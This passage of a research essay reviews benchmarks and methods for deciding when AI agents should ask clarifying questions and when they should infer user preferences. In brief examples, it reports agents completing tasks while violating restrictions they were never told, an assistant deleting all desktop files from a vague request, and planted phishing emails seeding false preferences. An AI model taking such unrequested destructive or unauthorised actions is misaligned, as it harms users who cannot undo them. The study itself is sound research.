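Agents seem least likely to ask about gaps that don't stop them working. In *AM-Bench*, agents completed 77 percent of tasks with full instructions and 78 percent when the instructions left out restrictions, such as a ban on opening certain files. But none of the latter runs both completed the task and respected the restrictions. The agents had little chance of following rules they hadn't been given, and nothing in the work prompted them to ask about any.

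The researchers then estimated how much answering the questions agents asked would have raised their success rate. The increase would have been 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but only 3 points when the restrictions were missing. If the head of sales forgets to say that the board must not see individual salespeople's figures, the agent can produce a polished report that includes them without ever having a reason to stop and ask.

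### Asking a useful question

LHAW used a language model to judge every attempt in which an agent had asked something, and found excessive or unnecessary questions in 38 percent of GPT-5.2's attempts. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31 percent of its attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro in 27 percent.

The most common fault was poor wording, which the judge found in 97 percent of GPT-5.2's attempts, usually because several questions were bundled into one. But this was only slightly more common in failed attempts than overall. Asking too few questions occurred in 26 percent of attempts overall but 48 percent of failures, and asking about the wrong thing occurred in 41 percent overall but 58 percent of failures. What an agent asks about probably affects the result more than how it words the question, at least when the user is a program that can handle long questions easily.

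Asking more questions doesn't necessarily recover more of the missing information. On the MCP-Atlas tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from being able to ask, but Sonnet 4.5 asked about half as many questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues similarly found that Qwen 3 Coder averaged six questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged four, yet Qwen obtained only slightly more information. Sonnet 4 looked through the code first and asked about what it couldn't find there, while Qwen asked straight away, including about details that were in the code.

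Recent agents still ask many unnecessary questions. Of the 609 questions agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, 24 percent were about something the user had left out, 53 percent were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were not about any requirement. Some of the repetition was probably welcome, because certain simulated users wanted to review actions before the agent took them, and agents mostly asked those users for confirmation. Developers can try to train agents to choose better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which missing details affect software tasks most and trains on the results.

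### Using the answer

An agent can ask the right question, get a correct reply and still produce the wrong result. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that after the user told Qwen 3 Coder which files to change, it often searched the code for them anyway. It solved 52 percent of the tasks in which it got the file locations from the user and 55 percent of those in which it didn't. In LHAW, failure to use the reply was fairly rare overall, but it appeared in 41 percent of the failed attempts in which Gemini 3 Flash had asked questions.

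*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. It adapts 100 software projects from jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client, decides when to stop, and then builds the software without further contact. A separate copy of the agent, with the same conversation in memory, takes a test on the client's requirements. This lets the researchers distinguish an agent that misunderstood a requirement from one that understood it but wrote faulty code.

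GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 percent of the projects without talking to the client, 49 percent after asking questions and 75 percent when it had the complete requirements from the start. The corresponding figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5, 39 and 71 percent. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models after asking questions, completing 67 percent. The scores without client contact are very low partly because the researchers' tests check for particular details, such as how to launch the program and what form its output takes, that an agent may have no way of knowing if it has never spoken to the client.

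Depending on the model, agents gave a wrong answer in the comprehension test for only 3 to 6 percent of the requirements that the client had fully explained. For a further 6 to 8 percent of all requirements, the agent explained the requirement correctly but its software failed the matching test. A project has about five requirements and fails if any test fails, so these software errors alone could cause as many as a third of the projects to fail.

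Luna's largest identifiable loss came before building began. With the full requirements, it would have scored another 26 points, which suggests that its questions missed a good deal. Yet its instructions told it to clarify critical details, the client was always available, and a second program checked each of the client's replies for accuracy. Real clients are less dependable, so agents would probably get less of the missing information from them.

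*PersonaCUABench* reports worse results for how agents use replies. When agents asked about a requirement the user had omitted, the final result met it in 14 of 20 cases on tasks that involved taking actions, but in only 10 of 33 on information tasks. The samples are small, and some failures were not the agents' fault because the simulated users could not always supply what was missing.

### Gaps that need no question

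Telling agents to ask about everything would be a mistake because some gaps are benign, though it could solve much of the problem if every gap were critical. On LHAW's benign MCP-Atlas tasks, all five models succeeded at least 90 percent of the time without asking, so questions could add very little. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 95 to 85 percent when it could ask, although with 20 tasks that is a difference of only two tasks. Users who have to answer questions about minor details, such as the number of decimal places in every table, might also reasonably decide to do the work themselves.

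Agents can distinguish between gaps to some extent. LHAW told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it, waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. It asked 266 questions across 300 attempts with the waiting user and 124 with the executive. It also asked more about outcome-critical gaps than benign ones. The rate ranged from about one question per attempt for critical gaps with the waiting user to one every four or five attempts for benign gaps with the executive.

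But the agent skipped some useful questions as well as needless ones. Being able to ask raised its average partial-progress score by 26 points with the waiting user and by 17 with the executive.

A success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent asks selectively. The figures in Scale's ranking appear to be the share of tasks solved. If so, a model could climb the ranking by asking about every doubtful detail, because the ranking doesn't penalize needless questions as Ask-F1 does.

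## Inferring what a person wants instead of asking

Premise 3 is that an agent often cannot infer the missing information from context. The case against it begins with the fact that people working together ordinarily state their needs briefly, as *Learning to Plan* (2025) points out, and don't list every preference. An assistant who had worked for the head of sales for five years would know that "quarter" means the financial quarter and that individual salespeople's figures stay out of board papers. If he had forgotten something, he would look it up in last quarter's report. If he asked her about each of these, she would think he was bad at his job.

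An agent can use the same kinds of evidence. It learned common conventions in training, and it can study the shared drive, her past messages, her corrections and even her screen. Liu and colleagues found that the project itself settled about half of what users later added, but that finding covers only one of these sources.

### Conventions learned in training

Models get a lot right without any evidence about the user. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compiled 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements, and the researchers checked how often the outputs met the other ten. In 41 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time.

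The figure was 71 percent for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 23 percent for requirements that apply in particular conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. An agent can therefore probably guess the layout of a board report, but is less likely to guess that one table must be removed if a bank will read it.

These guesses can also change when a developer updates the model. Performance on about 6 percent of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 percent after an update, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old, and the stronger ones guessed more of the requirements, so current models would probably score higher. But a user who relies on a default has no instruction to preserve it. Writing everything down also caused problems, as accuracy fell by as much as 19 percent when the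 prompts grew longer.

### Looking before asking

The planning-mode prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, distinguishes facts the agent can discover from preferences it usually can't. In one version, *Improve plan mode prompt*, the agent must search the likely files before it asks about a fact. It may ask only if it finds several plausible answers, finds nothing, or is unsure what the product should do. In another version, *Plan prompt*, the agent asks about preferences early because searching often won't reveal them.

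An agent can also infer preferences from files. If the shared drive holds eight board reports and none names a salesperson, the agent has evidence of an unwritten rule against naming salespeople.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In their example, Alice has been walking around a room with a fragile vase in the middle. She asks a robot to go to the purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase. Someone who didn't care about vases could easily have broken it by now, so the unbroken vase is evidence that Alice wants it intact. Unlike Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's box-carrying robot, Alice's robot can work out from the room that the vase matters.

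The robot considers different sets of preferences that Alice might have, each represented by weights on features such as broken vases. For each set, it works out how someone with those preferences would probably have behaved, and adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would leave the room as it is now:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

Here s₀ is the present state of the room, θ is a set of weights, and the sum covers every history τ that ends in s₀. The robot chooses the weights that make this probability highest. It then combines them with the reward it received for its own task.

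In small simulated worlds, this robot went around the vase. In another test it received no task, saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees, and correctly inferred that it should pick apples. But it broke a vase far from any route Alice would have taken, because she would have left that vase intact whether or not she cared about it. These tests relied on a correct model of how the world works and a hand-made list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models, and its algorithm reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state.

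All eight board reports leave out each salesperson's figures. This is good evidence of a rule against including them if the people writing the reports had the figures available each time, but almost no evidence if the company only started recording them last month.

### Learning from edits and earlier sessions

A user who corrects a draft reveals a preference without answering a question. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) built a writing assistant that learns from such corrections. After each substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, brief." The assistant stores the description with a numerical summary of the document. For each new document, the assistant finds up to five similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the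 result to its instructions, without changing the model's weights.

The researchers tested it on 200 documents per task, with GPT-4 playing a user whose preferences depended on the type of document. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, the best version needed about 32 percent less editing on summaries and 73 percent less on emails. But an assistant that inferred one general preference from the early edits needed about 35 percent more editing on summaries than the one that learned nothing. Similarly, an agent that learns from the head of sales' emails that she likes a chatty style could wrongly use that style in her board report.

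*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that works on understanding the user. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and wants. The second agent keeps complete records of past sessions, an analysis of each one, and an overall profile of the developer, which it updates after each session. If the developer asks for a web scraper without naming a software library, the coding agent can consult the second agent, which searches these records and suggests the library the developer would probably want.

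The main test used 500 software problems, rewritten as vague requests from simulated developers based on 15 profiles drawn from 453 real sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4, the coding agent solved 59.7 percent of the problems when it could consult the second agent and 18.1 percent when it couldn't. Part of this gap is probably because some simulated developers would answer only one question or refused to answer when the agent asked too many. The gap was smaller on vague problems without personal histories, where the agent solved 63.4 percent with the second agent and 51.9 percent without it.

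Access to past sessions was not enough by itself, because a person or program has to turn old conversations into usable conclusions about what the developer wants. The coding agent did worse when it searched the raw records alone than when the second agent helped, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet its success rate fell from 18.7 to 14.4 percent.

### Watching the user's screen

Past sessions contain only what the user did with the agent. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that collects evidence from everything the user does on a computer. It converts screenshots, emails and notifications into statements about the user, each with a confidence score, a list of supporting observations and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date. From a wedding invitation, for example, it might give full confidence to the statement that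 the user is invited to a wedding, and 0.4 to the statement that he needs to buy or rent a suit. As new evidence arrives, the system retrieves related statements and revises them.

In one study, 18 people each gave the system 200 of their emails and judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76 percent as correct, including every statement with the highest confidence score. An agent could use such scores to decide when to act without asking, but lower scores were less informative. The researchers evaluated the scores with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth (1 if the statement is correct, 0 if it isn't), so lower is better. The system scored 0.17, slightly better than the score of about 0.18 it would have received for giving every statement a confidence of 76 percent.

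Five other people then ran the system on their screens for five days. They rated 79 percent of its statements as correct, but the Brier score of its confidence ratings was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by giving every statement a 50 percent chance of being correct. The error came mostly from underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence. Some of the correct statements were facts such as the name of a participant's employer, which would rarely settle what a request means.

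Still, the assistant built on this system sometimes inferred things that participants wouldn't have mentioned in a request. It gave one participant ideas for a honeymoon but not a full itinerary, because it had learned that this person enjoys planning trips. Participants rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7.

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) adds learning from the user's reactions. Its assistant, Coco, watches the screen and decides when to offer help. Coco counts an offer as correct if the user engages with it and as a mistake if the user dismisses it. It also looks back for moments when it stayed silent and the user then got stuck or asked for help. Over a week of use by ten people, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does, rose from 0.199 to 0.515.

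On the first day, six of the ten users received no helpful suggestions. The study had no comparison group. Coco probably missed more opportunities to help than were counted, because the score included a missed opportunity only when the user explicitly asked for help. Coco can learn when to offer help, though. For example, one researcher's copy offered it whenever a "TODO" appeared on the screen by the second day, but by the fifth had learned to wait until the researcher was filling one in.

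Coco also provides some of the best evidence that watching users can work better than asking them. In simulations with three models, learning from users' reactions produced average F1 scores of 0.35 to 0.48, while giving the same models an accurate written description of each simulated user's preferences produced 0.27 to 0.39. The description amounts to a complete answer to "How do you like to be helped?" It worked better for some simulated users but was less useful on average than learning from reactions.

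### Two users the agent cannot tell apart

Two heads of sales at similar companies, with identical files, messages, past edits and screen recordings, might both ask for a quarterly sales report for the board. One decided on the drive to work that morning that a failing product line has to close, and she wants the report to make that case, while the other decided to defend it. An agent would see the same evidence in both cases, so it has no basis for treating them differently. If half of all such users want each report, no agent that relies on inference can satisfy more than half of them on average, however capable its model is.

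Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the same result:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | close) / P(evidence | defend)

Identical records are equally probable under both goals, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. The agent keeps its earlier belief, which it learned from other people's reports. For the same reason, the distant vase didn't show what Alice wanted.

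One sentence from the user can change the fraction. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) built a system that keeps a list of possible goals and has a language model play a person with each one. The system then calculates how likely each of these people would be to say what the user said. "I'd like something sweet" is more likely from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. Similarly, "make the case for closing the line" would be enough to tell the two heads of sales apart. If a person with no particular goal would be most likely to say what the user said, the system adds new goals to its list.

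A defender of inference could object that no two people have identical records, and more observation will distinguish some users who look alike in a smaller record. Perhaps one head of sales spent an hour the night before looking up redundancy costs, and an agent watching her screen could have noticed. But more observation won't reveal a decision that she made in the car and never wrote down, or one that she hasn't made yet. We can't tell from this example how often requests depend on such decisions.

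Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, tested how well agents act on preferences that users never volunteer. They gave 20 simulated users 284 standing rules between them, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. An agent first helped each user with everyday tasks, during which it could ask questions, and kept the transcripts. It then handled later tasks alone, each of which depended on one rule. Eight leading models scored 62 to 77 percentage points lower than they did when the researchers told them the relevant rule. Encouraging them to ask about lasting preferences during the earlier tasks closed at most 15.5 percent of the gap.

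The gap is this large partly because the researchers chose rules that go against what a helpful agent would normally do, and kept only test tasks that an agent usually failed without the rule. The experiment therefore shows that memory cannot supply a preference that was never stored in it, but does not measure how common such preferences are.

### Other costs of inference

An assistant's memories of a user can go out of date, often without the user saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says she cycles to work and, months later, mentions breaking her leg. The assistant should then stop recommending the bike, even though she never said she had stopped cycling. The benchmark contains 400 such changes, and the best model tested handled 55.2 percent of its questions correctly. Models often accepted an outdated assumption in a question, as when asked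 for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day." Newer models may do better. Estimating how quickly each memory will expire helps with gradual changes but can miss sudden ones, such as a broken leg.

Inference also requires the agent to collect personal information, much of which will never affect a task. In the email study, participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy, even though the system had a filter for private material. One participant found that the system had treated a phishing email as evidence of a personal interest, which suggests that an outsider could plant false preferences by sending messages. One of the five people who shared their screens said, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." All five were connected to the researchers, directly or through acquaintances.

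Coco addresses part of this problem by processing the screen on the user's machine, which needs only one consumer graphics card. Shao and colleagues still warn that others could use the same technology for surveillance. By comparison, asking the head of sales whether the report should recommend closing a product line takes a few seconds and requires no recording.

When an agent knows little about someone, it tends to fall back on what typical users want, which works badly for everyone else. The 15 developer profiles in *ToM-SWE* came mostly from English speakers, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the system may work less well for other groups. More data about one person can also create a stereotype. Some of the user models built from emails focused too heavily on a single hobby or a recent purchase.

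The user may also never notice a wrong inference in a polished report, whereas an unnecessary question is at least visible. To measure how hidden errors accumulate in coding, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of twenty requests from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains, because later work depended on mistakes they hadn't noticed. Agents assigned to review the work could barely tell whether it was correct.

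Those mistakes were coding errors. Misread intentions may be harder to catch, because software tests can't detect that a report supports the wrong decision. *CONTRA* (2026), which develops a method for choosing clarifying questions, argues that a wrong assumption takes more work to correct as more code is built on it.

### Inferring, stating the assumption and allowing corrections

An agent can avoid many questions by guessing and stating its guesses openly. For the sales report, it could put two lines above the draft: "This covers January to March, the financial quarter used in your last report. I have assumed that only the directors will read it." The head of sales can confirm both in a few seconds, or reply that the bank will receive a copy. She doesn't have to answer anything before the agent starts, and she has something specific to correct.

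Codex's planning prompt uses a version of this policy. When the agent asks about a preference, it offers two to four options and recommends one. If the user doesn't answer, it proceeds with the recommendation and records it as an assumption in the plan. In another version, *Change the prompt for planning and reasoning effort*, the agent groups its suggestions, labels them as provisional and makes them easy to override. It also treats a lack of response as acceptance. This is risky because a user who says nothing may not have read the suggestions.

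In the three-week field study of *ToM-SWE*, 17 developers received 174 suggestions about what they probably wanted. They accepted 74 percent as written, modified 12 percent and rejected 14 percent. If the agent had acted on all the suggestions without showing them first, about a quarter would have taken the work in a direction the developer hadn't chosen. The suggestions were much less successful when the request was extremely vague, so stating an assumption is most useful when the agent already has a reasonable guess.

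A participant in the screen-watching study wanted the same kind of check. The assistant had inferred, with low confidence, how familiar they were with PowerPoint, and they would have preferred it to ask before basing a suggestion on that guess.

The agent also has to know it is making an assumption. In *AM-Bench*, agents finished tasks without noticing that the instructions left out restrictions. An agent that never considers who else might read the board report won't write "I have assumed that only the directors will read it," and the head of sales will have nothing to correct. Developers could reduce this problem by having agents state the audience, period and purpose of every report, even when these seem obvious.

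Corrections also have to arrive in time. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, describes a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Explaining the assumption afterwards wouldn't bring the files back. OpenAI wants its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, and to ask when appropriate. The head of sales can easily fix a draft that covers the wrong quarter, but she can't take it back once the agent has emailed it to the board. The agent therefore has a stronger reason to ask before sending the report than before drafting it, depending on how likely its guess is to be wrong and how much harm the mistake would do.

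## When a question is worth asking

Before asking the head of sales a question, an agent has to weigh how likely its guess is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong guess would do her, and how much of her time the question would take. Decision theorists have made this kind of comparison since the 1960s using the value of information, which is how much better the expected result becomes if the agent learns something before it acts. The agent should ask if that improvement is worth more than the time the question would take.

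### The calculation

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, adapt the calculation to language-model agents. Let θ stand for one goal the user might have, b(θ) for the probability the agent gives to that goal, and U(θ, a) for how good the result of action a would be if θ were the goal. The best result the agent can expect if it acts now is

V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a)

Now suppose the agent asks question q and the user gives answer y. The agent updates its beliefs to b_y and picks the best action for those beliefs, which has an expected result of V(b_y). It doesn't know yet which answer it will get, so it averages over the possible answers, weighting each by p(y | q, b), the probability of that answer given what it believes now. If c is the cost of the question to the user, then

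net value of q = Σ_y p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b) − c

The agent asks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a net value above zero, it stops asking and acts.

Suppose the agent estimates a 70 percent chance that "quarter" means the financial quarter. The head of sales would spend 60 minutes on rework if the report covered the wrong quarter, while a question would take 5 minutes of her time. If the agent goes ahead with the financial quarter, the expected rework is 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes. If it asks, her answer settles which quarter she means, and no rework is expected. Asking therefore saves her an expected 18 − 5 = 13 minutes, so the agent should ask.

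The agent breaks even when its doubt multiplied by 60 minutes equals 5 minutes, which happens at about 8 percent doubt. If a glance at last quarter's report raises its confidence to 95 percent, the expected loss falls to 3 minutes and the agent should go ahead without asking. The agent has good reason to look before asking, because the glance takes none of her time.

The size of the possible loss matters as much as the doubt. If the agent has no idea which of two shades of blue she prefers, but changing the colour takes a minute, the expected loss from guessing is 30 seconds. If the agent is about to email the report to the board, and a mistake would mean ten hours of apologies and corrections for her, the break-even doubt falls below 1 percent. Being 95 percent sure is not enough to skip the question, because the expected loss is 30 minutes.

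A rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 90 percent" gets at least one of these cases wrong. Dong and colleagues compared such a rule with their own value-of-information method on two guessing games, in which naming an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing an illness earned 10. With the same penalty per question, their method kept asking about the illness for several rounds after the confidence rule had stopped.

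An answer also has no value if it wouldn't change what the agent does. If the agent already plans to leave individual salespeople's figures out of the report, those figures give it no reason to ask whether the bank will receive a copy.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied this kind of reasoning to software in which either the person or the program can take the next step. His test program, LookOut, read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Based on this estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar with an appointment already filled in.

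If p is the probability that the user wants an action, the expected value of taking it is

p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

The same formula gives the expected value of waiting and asking, each with its own values for the two outcomes. Suppose the agent has finished the sales report and is deciding whether to email it to the board. The values below are invented for illustration.

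| | She wants it sent | She doesn't want it sent |
|---|---|---|
| Send it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask her | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Wait | 0.6 | 1 |

The expected value is p for sending, 0.95 for asking, and 1 − 0.4p for waiting. The agent should therefore wait if p is below 12.5 percent, send if p is above 95 percent, and ask in between.

These thresholds change with the situation. If the board meets this afternoon, waiting when she wants the report sent might be worth only 0.2, and the agent should ask once p passes about 6 percent. Horvitz also points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should then be surer before it acts. LookOut let users set the thresholds.

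Several of Horvitz's twelve principles concern limiting the harm from mistakes. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing. When someone ignored its question, it withdrew after a while, but it waited longer if it estimated that the person probably wanted help. A sales-report agent could similarly deliver the figures and charts and leave the recommendation blank, which may be more useful to the user than a guess or another question.

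### Questions that lead to other questions

The calculation so far covers one question at a time. *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska et al., 2000) presents a procedure that repeatedly asks the question with the highest value of information and stops when the expected loss from its recommendation is small enough. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) shows that looking only one question ahead can undervalue questions, because an answer may be useful mainly for the next question it makes possible.

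In Boutilier's example, six possible outcomes form a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, worth about 0.05 each, but the system doesn't know which pair she likes. It can choose either a gamble with an even chance of each of two neighbouring outcomes or a safe option worth about 0.75. Without more information, every gamble has an expected value of about 0.35, so the system should choose the safe option.

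Suppose the system asks whether she likes outcome 6 and she says yes. She must also like either outcome 5 or outcome 1. If the system then gambles on 5 and 6, there is an even chance that she likes both (worth 0.95) or only one of them (worth 0.5). The average is 0.725, still below 0.75. If she says no, the best gamble is worth even less. Neither answer changes the decision, so a procedure that looks one question ahead gives the question a value of zero and never asks it.

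But a second question, about outcome 5, would then identify the pair and raise the expected value to 0.95. In the worst case the system needs three questions. If the answers are reliable, it ends up with about 0.9 instead of 0.75 after Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question.

The sales report could have the same structure. Asking "Is this report meant to persuade the board of something?" might not change the draft by itself, since the agent still wouldn't know what to argue if the answer were yes. But a yes would make the follow-up, "Of what?", much more valuable.

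Boutilier represents the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of someone who makes a series of decisions without seeing everything that matters. The user's preferences are the hidden part, and at each step the system either asks a question or makes its final decision. Apart from a discount for delay, the value of the agent's position becomes

V*(b) = max { V(b), max_q [ Σ_y p(y | q, b) V*(b_y) − c(q) ] }

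V* appears on both sides because, after each answer, the agent can again either act or ask. In this model, answers can be wrong, with a known error rate, so the agent treats each one as uncertain evidence.

Computing V* exactly is impractical, so Boutilier approximated it in advance with a simple function. The resulting program usually asked few questions, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical ones. Dong and colleagues avoid this computation by looking only one question ahead, so their agent can fail in the same way as in Boutilier's example.

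### Asking early enough

An answer is usually worth less once the agent has built on a guess. Suppose the 60 minutes of rework accumulate evenly as the agent works on the report. Halfway through, 30 of those minutes are already lost if the guess was wrong. An answer can then save only the other 30, so its expected value falls from 18 minutes to 9. The question stops being worth 5 minutes when the work is about 72 percent complete.

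A 2026 experiment measured how quickly this value falls. The researchers ran 84 of *LHAW*'s incomplete tasks more than 6,000 times in total on four models. In each run, they either withheld the missing information throughout or supplied it once the model had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent as many actions as it normally took with the complete request. They supplied it in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

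The table shows pass@3 (success in at least one of three attempts) for the MCP-Atlas tool-use tasks and the SWE-Bench Pro code-repair tasks.

| Missing information | Full request | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas: input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| MCP-Atlas: constraint | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
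| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10 percent of the way through a task was almost as good as having it from the start. By 30 percent, about three-quarters of the benefit was gone, and by 70 percent there was none left. Information about inputs, such as which file to use, lost value more gradually. Learning the constraints made no clear difference at any point, but agents rarely solved those tasks even with the full request, so there was almost no benefit to lose.

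The researchers explain the curves by how soon an agent commits to a guess. One MCP-Atlas task asked for data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", and without further information all three models produced JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. When told 10 percent of the way through the task that the user wanted CSV, a plain table format, they used it from the start. By the halfway point, two of the three had built their work around JSON and had to discard three to five actions. By 90 percent, all three had finished in the wrong format.

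An agent that doesn't know which database table holds the customer records makes fewer early commitments. It lists the tables and examines their columns, which narrows the possibilities even if nobody answers its question. A late answer can still stop it from querying the wrong table at the last step.

The experiment's main conclusions are stronger than these results support. One is that any type of clarification that arrives after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than if it had never asked. That fits the results for input information on MCP-Atlas, where agents succeeded 25 percent of the time when it arrived at the 90 percent point and 33 percent when it never arrived. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a constraint supplied at the 90 percent point raised success from 56 to 68 percent, and late goal and input information also helped. Another conclusion is that goal information loses nearly all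 its value after the 10 percent point, which did not happen on SWE-Bench Pro either.

The samples are also small. The MCP-Atlas goal row covers 18 combinations of task and model, so the drop from 78 to 50 percent is a difference of five of them. Some SWE-Bench Pro scores are higher than those for the full request, probably by chance and perhaps also because a separate message is harder to overlook than a detail in a long prompt. On a third benchmark, which uses office tasks, agents succeeded less than 30 percent of the time even when they had all the information, and the timing of goal information had no reliable effect.

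In a separate test on those office tasks, the researchers gave three models a tool for asking questions, told them that important information might be missing, and let them choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that none of the models asked at the best time for a question about the goal, but their estimate of the best time comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. The results on the office tasks don't show that asking later hurt these agents' performance.

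Trinh and colleagues found that agents discovered many gaps only after exploring, so asking everything at the start isn't a complete solution either. An agent can begin with work that doesn't commit it to one reading of the task, and ask its questions before going further. For example, it could read last quarter's report and check the sales database, ask about the period and purpose, and then write the argument. Questions about individual files can wait until the agent needs those files.

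### Where the numbers come from

The worked example gave the agent's confidence as 70 percent. A real agent has to estimate its own confidence, and the calculation works only if the estimate is calibrated, meaning that the agent is right about 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. If it reports 95 percent confidence about the quarter but is right in only 80 percent of such cases, the true expected loss is 12 minutes, not 3, and the agent will skip a question it should have asked.

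Agents' stated confidence is often too high. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested GPT-5.1 on shopping, household and web tasks and found it overconfident on all five benchmarks. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and prompting method.

An agent can be confident in its next action and still doubt that it understood the request. Matsnev therefore had agents report the two separately and ask for clarification when their doubt about the request reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This improved decisions about when to ask across five models. But GPT-5.1 still asked about only around 10 percent of incomplete shopping requests, and lowering the threshold to 0.25 raised this to 12.5 percent. Making the agents report more kinds of uncertainty also slightly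 reduced their average success at the tasks.

An agent's stated confidence can become less reliable as a task goes on. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed four models through runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone, and averages over whole runs hid overconfidence that appeared late. A developer who checks only the average could therefore trust an agent too much when it decides, late in a run, whether to check in.

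Using value of information to choose questions can still work when the estimates are imperfect. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash assign probabilities to the user's possible goals, simulate possible answers to each question, and estimate how those answers would change the probabilities. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the models were less well calibrated on medical diagnosis than on animals.

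It did worse when the penalty for asking questions was higher. In the mixed guessing games, Gemini scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored zero. The models also chose from prepared actions and questions, which an agent writing a board report doesn't have.

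In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to newer models and got poor results. They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users. They scored the burden of each question as one unit, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. When human annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they found the one with the higher burden score more tiring in 75 percent of the cases where they had a preference. A fixed c therefore leaves out part of the burden a question puts on the user.

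The value-of-information filter did not reduce this burden compared with letting agents ask freely. A simple limit of one to three questions reduced it by 36 to 73 percent and kept 86 to 94 percent of the total reward. But agents earned much of that reward without asking anything, and the limits kept only 49 to 80 percent of the extra reward that questions brought.

The researchers then gave three GPT models both the filter and the limit. These agents asked about as many questions as agents with only the limit, but a language-model judge rated their questions less valuable, and the agents earned 4.5 fewer points out of 100. In an earlier check, the filter's estimates had not correlated with the judge's ratings of the questions it approved.

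This is stronger evidence against the models' estimates than against the formula. The filter measured how much an answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation but did not account for how much harm a wrong interpretation would do, so it could rank a question about the shade of blue above one about the quarter. Until agents can also estimate that harm, a limit on the number of questions may be more dependable. The right limit depends on the model. When each unit of cost counted as three points of lost reward, the three models that gained most from their questions did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

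### When the user doesn't know the answer

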